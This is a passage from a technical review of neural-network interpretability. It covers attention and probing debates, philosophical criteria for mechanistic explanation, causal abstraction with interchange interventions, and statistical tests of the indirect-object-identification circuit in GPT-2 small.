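| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention was a useful guide even for a different model, so it wasn't arbitrary. The adversary's attention was a much worse guide on three of the four datasets. But with a milder setting on IMDb, one adversary matched the original's F1 score, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while its attention diverged by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. They thought attention might still provide a plausible explanation, one that people find reasonable, though only tests with people could show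 that.

Later work left the matter unsettled. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) pointed out that researchers can't tell whether an adversary has found a bogus explanation or another good one unless they know which explanations are plausible for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get them to produce different attention. Alternatives may therefore be easy to find partly because the tasks are simple yes-or-no ones.

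The dispute established that a picture of attention can't by itself show why a model gave its answer. The same problem arises in transformers, because after the first layer the vector at each position can contain information from earlier positions, as the induction head requires. Mechanistic researchers still publish attention patterns as evidence of what a head does, but they now more often add an intervention to check.

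### Does a probe read the network or learn the task?

The other argument concerned probes. A probe that labels nouns and verbs correctly may have found grammatical information in the activations, or it may have recognised each word and memorised its usual label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much a probe can memorise. They worked with ELMo, a recurrent language model, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined

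selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared several probes:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost equally on the real task. But the large neural probe learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3 per cent accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, didn't reliably help, but making the probes smaller did.

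Selectivity could also reverse a conclusion about the model. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy alone might have led researchers to conclude that the first layer represents parts of speech better, when it may simply make the word easier to identify.

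Other researchers accepted the need for controls but disputed the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task a word always has the same tag, which makes the task unlike language and rewards memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measured how briefly the labels can be encoded given the activations, with a complicated probe adding to the length. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. Hewitt and Liang's measure ranked it the least selective of the probes compared, though another test in the same study had ranked it the most selective. The study questioned the assumption that activations can't contain the information a random task requires. The random tags depend on which word is present,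 and a language model's activations usually contain this information.

Researchers still use these controls on current models, adapting them to whatever shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on two models with 7 to 8 billion weights to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would work when patched in. Early states work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. At the layers it focused on, all 50 real probes beat their controls. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

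Even a highly selective probe may find information that the network never uses. This concern and the one about selectivity both apply to linear probes for properties such as truthfulness. Saphra and Wiegreffe extend the criticism to sparse autoencoders, which they treat as probes trained without labels, and to the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into predictions of the next token. In each case, researchers must intervene on the model to show that it depends on the information they found.

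### Does the ambiguity come from a social divide?

Saphra and Wiegreffe think "mechanistic" has so many meanings because two communities, established language researchers and newcomers, studied the same models separately. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, and a few opposed publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many established researchers didn't know this work existed. When they found it, several complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing probing and ignoring five years of literature.

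Their best evidence is an influential 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste rather than defining it strictly. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, which edits facts in a model and itself uses patching. He also credited patching to the 2022 ROME paper, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. It's hard to find a technical principle that would include patching in the field but exclude ROME.

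The divide between communities explains the broad technical use of "mechanistic" less well. The first explicit definition, from 2021, compared the work to reverse engineering. A workshop's 2024 definition added that this often means examining weights and activations, but didn't specify which methods counted, so readers could easily take any study of internals to qualify. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say this drift may have been inevitable. Words can also be ambiguous without such a divide. In the dispute over attention, both sides belonged to the older community but disagreed about whether an explanation has to be faithful. Saphra and Wiegreffe reply that researchers usually settle such disagreements in shared venues, whereas "mechanistic" came to mark membership of a group.

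They support the thesis with examples, many of them social media posts, and assign papers to a community based on the lead authors' backgrounds and contacts. A stronger test would compare papers from both groups that use the same method, and check whether the label "mechanistic" still depends on the authors' community. Without that test, the thesis is convincing for the two cultural uses but doubtful as an account of the whole ambiguity.

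### What the newer community added

The complaint about reinvention is fair for some methods, but the newcomers also made original contributions. Earlier researchers had described attention heads one at a time. The work on induction heads explained how two heads in different layers combine, and Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that it went beyond earlier research. Elhage and colleagues derived part of that explanation from the weights, whereas probing studies had mostly used activations. Olah and colleagues had also proposed a general research programme, with claims about features, circuits and universality that others could try to refute.

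Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes Olah as one of the first to try to open the black box systematically, though he admits that his view reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to argue that every part of the programme was new. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, and compare today's search for circuits to research from the 1990s that extracted simple formal machines from recurrent networks. The newcomers have a stronger claim to having combined these ideas into one programme and persuaded many people to work on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with much of the field's popularity. That popularity attracted students and grants, which gave established researchers a reason to adopt the label too.

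### Has the divide narrowed by 2026?

The two groups have probably grown closer. Saphra herself co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues, along with several other established language researchers. The survey describes once-scattered communities as converging under the term "mechanistic interpretability", starts its history in the 1960s, and has a section on control tasks for probes. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also think the clash led to a productive dialogue. Sharkey and colleagues, many of them from the newer community, published their list of open problems in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. This evidence comes from prominent papers, though, and nobody seems to have measured whether the two groups now cite each other more.

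The definitions have converged less. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include methods that only observe a network, and report that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, which is close to the broad technical use. Barez and colleagues require support for causal claims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and require explanations to be "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". That is, an explanation should concern the model itself, describe what is really there, give the causal steps, and be open to refutation. A probing study with no intervention would count as mechanistic for Kowalska and Kwaśnicka but not for the others.

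## What must an explanation of a network satisfy to be valid?

Suppose a network takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. A researcher claims that it adds *a* and *b* first and then *c*. The researcher can't confirm this from the network's outputs alone, because adding *b* and *c* first would give the same totals. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) used this example to introduce a formal test for such claims. The test draws on older philosophical work on what an explanation must contain.

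### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published one of the best-known accounts of mechanisms in 2000. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the tradition to which their account belongs as holding that a mechanism consists of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. On this view, an explanation of the adding network would have to name the parts (say, a group of neurons in the second layer), state what they do (combine *a* and *b*) and show how their arrangement yields the sum. A list of neurons that matter for addition would not be enough, because it leaves out what they do.

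On James Woodward's account, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of this to networks. One variable directly affects another if switching the first between two values, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. A successful probe for *a* + *b* doesn't meet this standard, because the explanation has to predict what happens when someone changes the neurons that the probe reads.

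The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can analyse a system that processes information. At the computational level, we ask what the system computes and why. The adding network, for example, computes a sum. At the algorithmic level, we ask what steps it takes and how it represents the numbers along the way. At the implementation level, we ask how hardware carries out those steps. Researchers already know essentially everything about a network's implementation, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out, but they mostly don't know its algorithm.

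Williams and colleagues warn against treating one level of description as the true one. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event or ask how ion channels produce it, and both descriptions are mechanistic. They therefore reject the assumption that a network has a single correct set of parts. They think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They also want researchers to use behaviour more as evidence. If the adding network made mistakes only when *a* + *b* came to more than 9, that would suggest it computes *a* + *b* at some point.

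### Faithfulness and plausibility

In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged researchers to separate an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the way the model reached its output. The claim that the network adds *a* and *b* first is plausible before anyone has looked inside, because people usually add from left to right. Few people would have guessed that a network does modular addition with Fourier transforms, yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite that account as an example of a faithful explanation. Asking people whether an explanation seems reasonable therefore tests only its plausibility.

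Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the state *s*ᵢ it predicts at each layer *i* also closely matches the network's activations *x*ᵢ. The explanations "*a* + *b* first" and "*b* + *c* first" are both behaviourally faithful to any network that adds correctly, but they predict different intermediate steps.

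### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid in mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four criteria:

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, not the larger product, which may run tools or combine several models. An account based on reading a chatbot's written reasoning doesn't qualify.
- Ontic: it refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" gives a series of causes, but there is no aether.
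- Causal-mechanistic: it gives the causal steps from start to finish, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to something real but gives no steps. Correlations (ice cream sales rise on days with shark attacks), purposes (the heart exists to pump blood) and general laws (metals expand when heated) don't give any either.
- Falsifiable: some possible result would count against it. The claim about the adding network qualifies if it predicts what the network will output after a particular intervention.

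Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these criteria only to decide which explanations count as mechanistic, and they expect other kinds to be useful too. The third criterion is so strict that, taken literally, it excludes the account of induction heads in large models, for the same reason that the demand for a complete causal path does.

The second criterion is hard to check because researchers can't directly observe which features exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could look for them. To decide whether a pattern of activations represents some property, they adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The pattern must carry information about the property, so that a probe could read it. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent.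 Pasting it in from an input that has the property should make the network more likely to treat the current input as having it. A probe tests only the first condition, while ablation and patching test the other two.

### Do networks contain explanations?

Explanatory faithfulness requires something inside the network for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume this exists and call it the ur-explanation, an ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. They argue that a network that does well on new data must have learned regularities, and that regularities allow a shorter description. For example, an equation and a starting point can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions.

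Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam and others used to defend belief in scientific theories. It holds that theories are probably close to the truth, because their accurate new predictions would otherwise be a miracle. They apply the argument first to networks, which predict so well that their internal representations probably correspond to things in the world. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation, which probably matches the ur-explanation if it predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions.

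The first step of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument supports less than they conclude from it. A network's success suggests that it has learned some structure, but they concede in a footnote that this structure could be a large collection of rough rules of thumb, each useful on some inputs. Success also doesn't establish their claim that there is only one ideal account, which Williams and colleagues would dispute.

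The second step depends on how many wrong explanations could pass the same test. Suppose researchers try 1,000 candidate explanations, of which 10 are correct, and every correct one passes the test along with 5 per cent of the rest. About 60 will pass, but only about one in six will be correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that one formal version of the no-miracles argument ignored base rates, and cite a later version that avoids the mistake. They also suspect that the significance levels researchers use are much too lenient to establish explanatory faithfulness.

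They admit several other limits:

- The best explanation depends on what the researcher wants to do with it. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly, and each also has to choose how to measure precision.
- Every method brings assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that few are active at once.
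- An explanation of the model may not explain the system around it, especially if several models interact, much as studying one bird may not explain the flock.
- Low-level explanations may not add up to high-level ones. Physicists don't know in general whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics.

### Causal abstraction

To compare an explanation with a network step by step, we need a translation, since "*a* + *b* = 9" is a statement about a number and the state of a layer is a long vector. Causal abstraction supplies one. Geiger and colleagues define it in 2023 with these ingredients:

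- *H*, a high-level algorithm: a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from others.
- *L*, the low-level network, described in the same way, with activations as its variables.
- An alignment, which assigns each variable of *H* its own group of activations in *L* and gives a map from the group's values to the variable's values. It can leave some activations out.

Together, the maps give a function *τ*, which translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and a function *ω*, which translates interventions. *H* is an abstraction of *L* under the alignment if, for every intervention *i* that *ω* can translate,

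*τ*(state of *L* after *i*) = state of *H* after *ω*(*i*)

If an algorithm explains a network, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. The translation depends on how we align the algorithm's variables with parts of the network, so *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) counts an algorithm as a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment.

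The groups can be made of directions in the activations instead of neurons. For example, a network might store two yes-or-no values along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so that neither of its two neurons alone holds either value. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives each value its own coordinate. Researchers can then test one value by replacing its coordinate and reversing the rotation. The choice of translation, here a rotation, needs limits, because the criterion is provably too easy to meet if any translation is allowed.

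### The three-number test

Researchers usually test for causal abstraction with interchange interventions. They do activation patching once in the network and once in the algorithm, then compare the two outputs.

One algorithm for adding *a*, *b* and *c* first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then outputs *S* + *c*. On the base input (1, 2, 3), *S* is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 9), *S* is 9. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set *S* to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

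Now we do the same in the network. We run it on the source input, copy the activations at the site where we think it holds *a* + *b*, and paste them into its run on the base input. If the site holds *a* + *b*, the output should be 12. If it holds *b* + *c*, we have pasted in 14, and the network adds the 1 from the base input to get 15.

An output of 12 would rule out *b* + *c*, but it wouldn't establish *a* + *b*. If the site held only *c*, we would have pasted in 9, and 1 + 2 + 9 is also 12. These are the predictions for the same base input and three different source inputs:

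| What the site holds | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| *b* + *c* | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| *a* + *c* | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| *c* alone | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The middle column shows the input pair that Geiger and colleagues used as an illustration in 2021, which can't distinguish between the three partial sums. The pair in the last column distinguishes all five possibilities. A researcher who chose inputs without working out what the rival hypotheses predict could easily pick an uninformative pair, which is one reason to test many pairs.

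The usual summary is interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (patches after which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (patches tried)

Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs of base and source. Suppose the site holds *a* + *b* and we test the hypothesis that it holds *b* + *c*. The hypothesis predicts the correct output only if *a* and *c* differ by the same amount between base and source. This happens in 6.7 per cent of pairs, so the wrong hypothesis would score 0.067, while the right one would score 1.

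### Correct answers with the wrong steps

If the base and source are the same input, patching changes nothing, and interchange intervention accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. The measure becomes informative when they differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs, but whose interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25 per cent. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, which makes 32 patches. The network and the algorithm disagree after six of them.

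Another example shows how easy it is to accept a wrong account. Geiger and colleagues (2023) describe a tiny network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. One neuron computes how far *x*₁ exceeds *x*₂, or 0 if it doesn't. A second does the same with the inputs swapped, and a third adds *x*₁ and *x*₂. The output is half the sum of the three neurons' values. For inputs 4 and 7, these values are 0, 3 and 11, so the output is 7.

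They simplify this network by ignoring the third neuron, merging the other two into one variable, and reducing that variable to a yes-or-no value for whether *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂. The resulting algorithm compares the two numbers and outputs the larger. It matches the network on every input, and they present it as an abstraction of the network.

However, it fails the patching test. With (4, 7) as the base and (9, 4) as the source, the first two neurons hold 5 and 0 in the source run, so the algorithm's variable is "yes". Pasting "yes" into the algorithm's run on the base makes it output the first number, 4. Pasting 5 and 0 into the network gives half of 5 + 0 + 11, which is 8. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers instead of choosing one of them, and the simplified account leaves that size out.

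### How much agreement establishes

If the network and the algorithm agreed on all million pairs, the output after every patch would reflect *a* and *b* from the source and *c* from the base. So the whole effect of *a* and *b* on the output would pass through the site, and none of the effect of *c* would. That is a much stronger result than finding that a probe can read *a* + *b* there.

Passing these tests still wouldn't show that the network has added *a* and *b* by that point. A site that holds both numbers, for a later layer to add, would pass them all. Success means only that the site holds enough to determine the sum and that nothing else about the two numbers affects the output, although Geiger and colleagues say it would mean the network combines them at the site. To tell whether the site holds the sum or both numbers, researchers would have to patch parts of it separately.

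*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) acknowledges that perfect agreement is unlikely in practice for networks trained on complex tasks, so researchers report a score. A score of 95 per cent could mean that the algorithm fails at random on one pair in twenty, or every time on one kind of input. An average can hide such patterns. In one of the paper's examples, two ways of handling the last digits of a sum agree 55 per cent of the time and differ by 10 whenever there is a carry, which gives an average difference of 4.5. Some theorists have proposed reporting the largest error instead of the average.

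Geiger and colleagues dealt with partial agreement differently in 2021. They tested whether the language model BERT could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using artificial sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT was right on 88 per cent of a difficult test set, compared with 46 per cent for a recurrent network. The researchers hypothesised that BERT works through the sentences in parts, for example by first determining how the two object phrases relate and then using the result to reach its answer.

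They took 1,000 sentence pairs that the model had answered correctly and patched between every two of them, making a million patches for each location. Probes could recover the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location, but patching had the predicted effect at only a few. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every patch, in both directions, had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found a sizeable set in BERT for almost every part of the algorithm, but much smaller sets in the recurrent network.

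This is good evidence that BERT does something like the proposed algorithm some of the time. But as they say, the explanation holds only for the examples in the set. They selected the set by its results, so the explanation also comes with no rule for deciding whether a new sentence belongs to the set.

The score also depends on which inputs researchers choose. If *a* equalled *c* in every test input, as in (2, 5, 2), then *a* + *b* would always equal *b* + *c*, and the wrong hypothesis would score 100 per cent instead of 6.7. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. Interchange interventions also use only activations that some input produces, so a good score doesn't show that the hypothesis holds for other activations, such as those that strong steering can create.

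Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving out uninformative patches. In the BERT study, every set had to include at least one patch that changed the algorithm's answer. Without that condition, a site with no effect on the output could have scored well on examples that all had the same answer.

### Does a valid explanation have to be simple?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four criteria do not require an explanation to be simple or understandable to humans. A printout of all the arithmetic for one input would seem to meet all four, because it concerns the model, refers to real activations, gives every causal step and could be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still think such a printout is usually a bad explanation, since it is neither concise nor illuminating.

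One argument for requiring simplicity is that explaining something means making it understandable, and Geiger and colleagues note that the low-level causal facts about a network don't do that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld in linking understanding to compression, but add that a short description isn't enough. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They suggest that a humanly understandable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights, and not at all with the number of inputs it covers.

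Leaving out detail can also make a causal claim more accurate. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, an explanation that gives the exact activations of 300 neurons may wrongly suggest that the exact values matter.

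The argument against requiring explanations to be simple is that a network may not work in a simple way. If it adds numbers using hundreds of overlapping rules of thumb, a short explanation will be inaccurate, and insisting on one encourages researchers to accept explanations that are merely plausible. The network that outputs the larger of two numbers is a small example, since "it compares them and picks the larger" is simpler than what the network actually does.

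Explanations may also be hard to make intelligible, because networks may use concepts that people lack. People could learn some of these with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones that can't be translated into human terms "alien concepts", and think that interpretability may be fundamentally flawed if a model relies on many of them. They call the contrary hope the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and its weak form that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and say that convincing evidence against even the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider their direction.

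It seems better to judge an explanation's validity separately from its simplicity and ease of understanding. Whether a patch at a certain site will produce 12 or 15 doesn't depend on how easy the explanation is to follow. Simplicity matters when researchers decide how much detail to leave out, and causal abstraction lets them omit detail and then test whether the remaining explanation is still true. If only a long explanation passes the test, they can publish a short one as an approximation, provided they report how often it fails and on which inputs.

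## How well do circuit explanations survive testing?

The most tested circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the paper calls the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names and measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other (*e*³·⁵⁶ ≈ 35). The model scored the correct name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

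### Twenty-six heads and their roles

A person could solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out these steps, and sorted them into seven classes:

| Class | Acts at | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy "John" into that position |
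| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it was |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Do the same job by matching, with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | The last word | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
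| Negative name movers | The last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The last word | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output, using a kind of activation patching they called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and replaced one head's activations with those from a matching sentence about three unrelated people, but only along chosen paths, such as the one leading straight to the output. Patching three heads in the late layers sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 59 per cent of their attention on "Mary". They promoted whichever name they attended to over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers called them name movers, then looked for the heads that determine where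 the name movers attend, and so on back towards the input.

The most specific claim in the account is that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself. To test where this information comes from, the researchers patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations from sentences where that position was different. This did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. The figure fell below 8 per cent when they used sentences with different names in the same positions.

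If the circuit eliminates whichever name occurs twice, repeating both names should make the model more likely to choose the wrong one. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the example. Across such passages, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The researchers admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. They also couldn't fully explain why it worked, because the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well in these passages.

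The account leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it, replacing each outside head's activation with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. The average preserves what those sentences have in common, such as their grammar, and removes information about which name occurs twice. They then checked three properties. Below, *M* is the model, *C* is the circuit, *F* is the average logit difference, and *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit without a set of heads *K*.

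- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's 3.56.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| should be small for every *K* in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should stay similar when they lose the same heads.
- Minimality: for every head *v* in the circuit there should be some *K* for which removing *v* as well makes a large difference to *F*(*C* ∖ *K*).

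Completeness matters because a model may have two separate mechanisms for the same task, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still performs the task.

Nobody can check every subset *K* of the 26 heads, since there are about 67 million. The incompleteness scores were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for bad cases by adding one component at a time, they found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common. The minimality test used a low threshold, and every component met it by changing the result by at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference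 for some *K*.

The researchers also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. It scored 0.1 on faithfulness, where lower is better, so there was no reason to prefer the full circuit on faithfulness alone. The smaller circuit did much worse on completeness when they removed whole classes of heads or random sets of heads, but when they searched for bad cases, they found similarly large failures in both circuits.

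### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They removed all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Eight heads that normally did something else had started to promote "Mary". Researchers now call this self-repair, and it makes ablation a less reliable measure of importance. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the score of the right token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.5 because other components make up the remaining 1.5. Anyone who looks only at the drop will underrate the head by a factor of four.

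Some of the repair comes from heads that normally lower the answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the two negative name movers account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task. Unlike the backup heads, they lower the score of names that earlier heads have already promoted, so they lower the answer's score less when the name movers are removed.

Self-repair also occurs outside the IOI sentences. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated the heads of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a million tokens of ordinary training text. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but ablating them still had a small, noticeable effect.

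### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the IOI circuit as it was and changed details of the test. Each change below seems reasonable on its own:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
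| Use activations from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every position, not only where the account allows it | Lower |
| Average over more sentences when computing the replacement | Higher |
| Use only sentences that begin "When John and Mary" | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The last change is only in the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85 per cent. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 67 and 300, which average 183. Wang and colleagues used the first method. With the second, individual sentences can dominate the average, and Miller and colleagues found some with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

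Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test that best fits their claim keeps only those connections at those positions and removes all others. The median score on that test was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit alone preferred "Mary" more strongly than the whole model did. This suggests that something outside the circuit normally weakens the preference. Scores also varied widely between sentences under every method, so a circuit can average near 100 per cent while overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others.

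Faithfulness scores aren't necessarily arbitrary, however. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations outside the circuit to zero removes all the information they carry, so the circuit must include the components that determine that a name should come next. Replacing those activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select the right name.

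Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, using a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. The model outputs the proportion of the letters so far that are *x*. One of its connections carries only the letters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the model, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so the connection belongs in the circuit under the first method and not under the second. Three automatic circuit-finding algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model and on another compiled one. When Miller and colleagues made each search use the same ablation that defined the correct circuit, all three algorithms recovered the circuits exactly.

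### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three strict tests to six circuits. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other about half the time. For independence, the performance of what remains after removing the circuit should not help predict the full model's performance. For minimality, removing any connection in the circuit should have a larger effect than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added.

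| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs show that a circuit can pass the tests, but the two circuits from GPT-2 small, the only full language model in the set, failed every test. Some of these failures are less serious than they look, because a circuit fails the equivalence test even if it falls only slightly short of the model, as long as it does so consistently. Passes can also mislead, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test detects no significant problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests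 miss real problems.

Shi and colleagues tested minimality differently from Wang and colleagues, whose findings they seem to contradict. Wang and colleagues could remove other heads before testing a given head, which exposes its contribution even if it has a backup. Shi and colleagues removed single connections from the intact circuit, where a backup can hide the loss. They then removed several at a time, and could take out about 20 per cent of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the circuit for years with little effect on faithfulness.

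Both circuits did far better on an easier test, where they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Wang and colleagues therefore found something real, but were wrong about exactly which connections belong to it.

### Testing what the parts do

The tests described so far check which heads belong in the circuit. A circuit could pass them all even if the labels in Wang and colleagues' table were wrong. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the same laboratory, Redwood Research, tests the labels as well.

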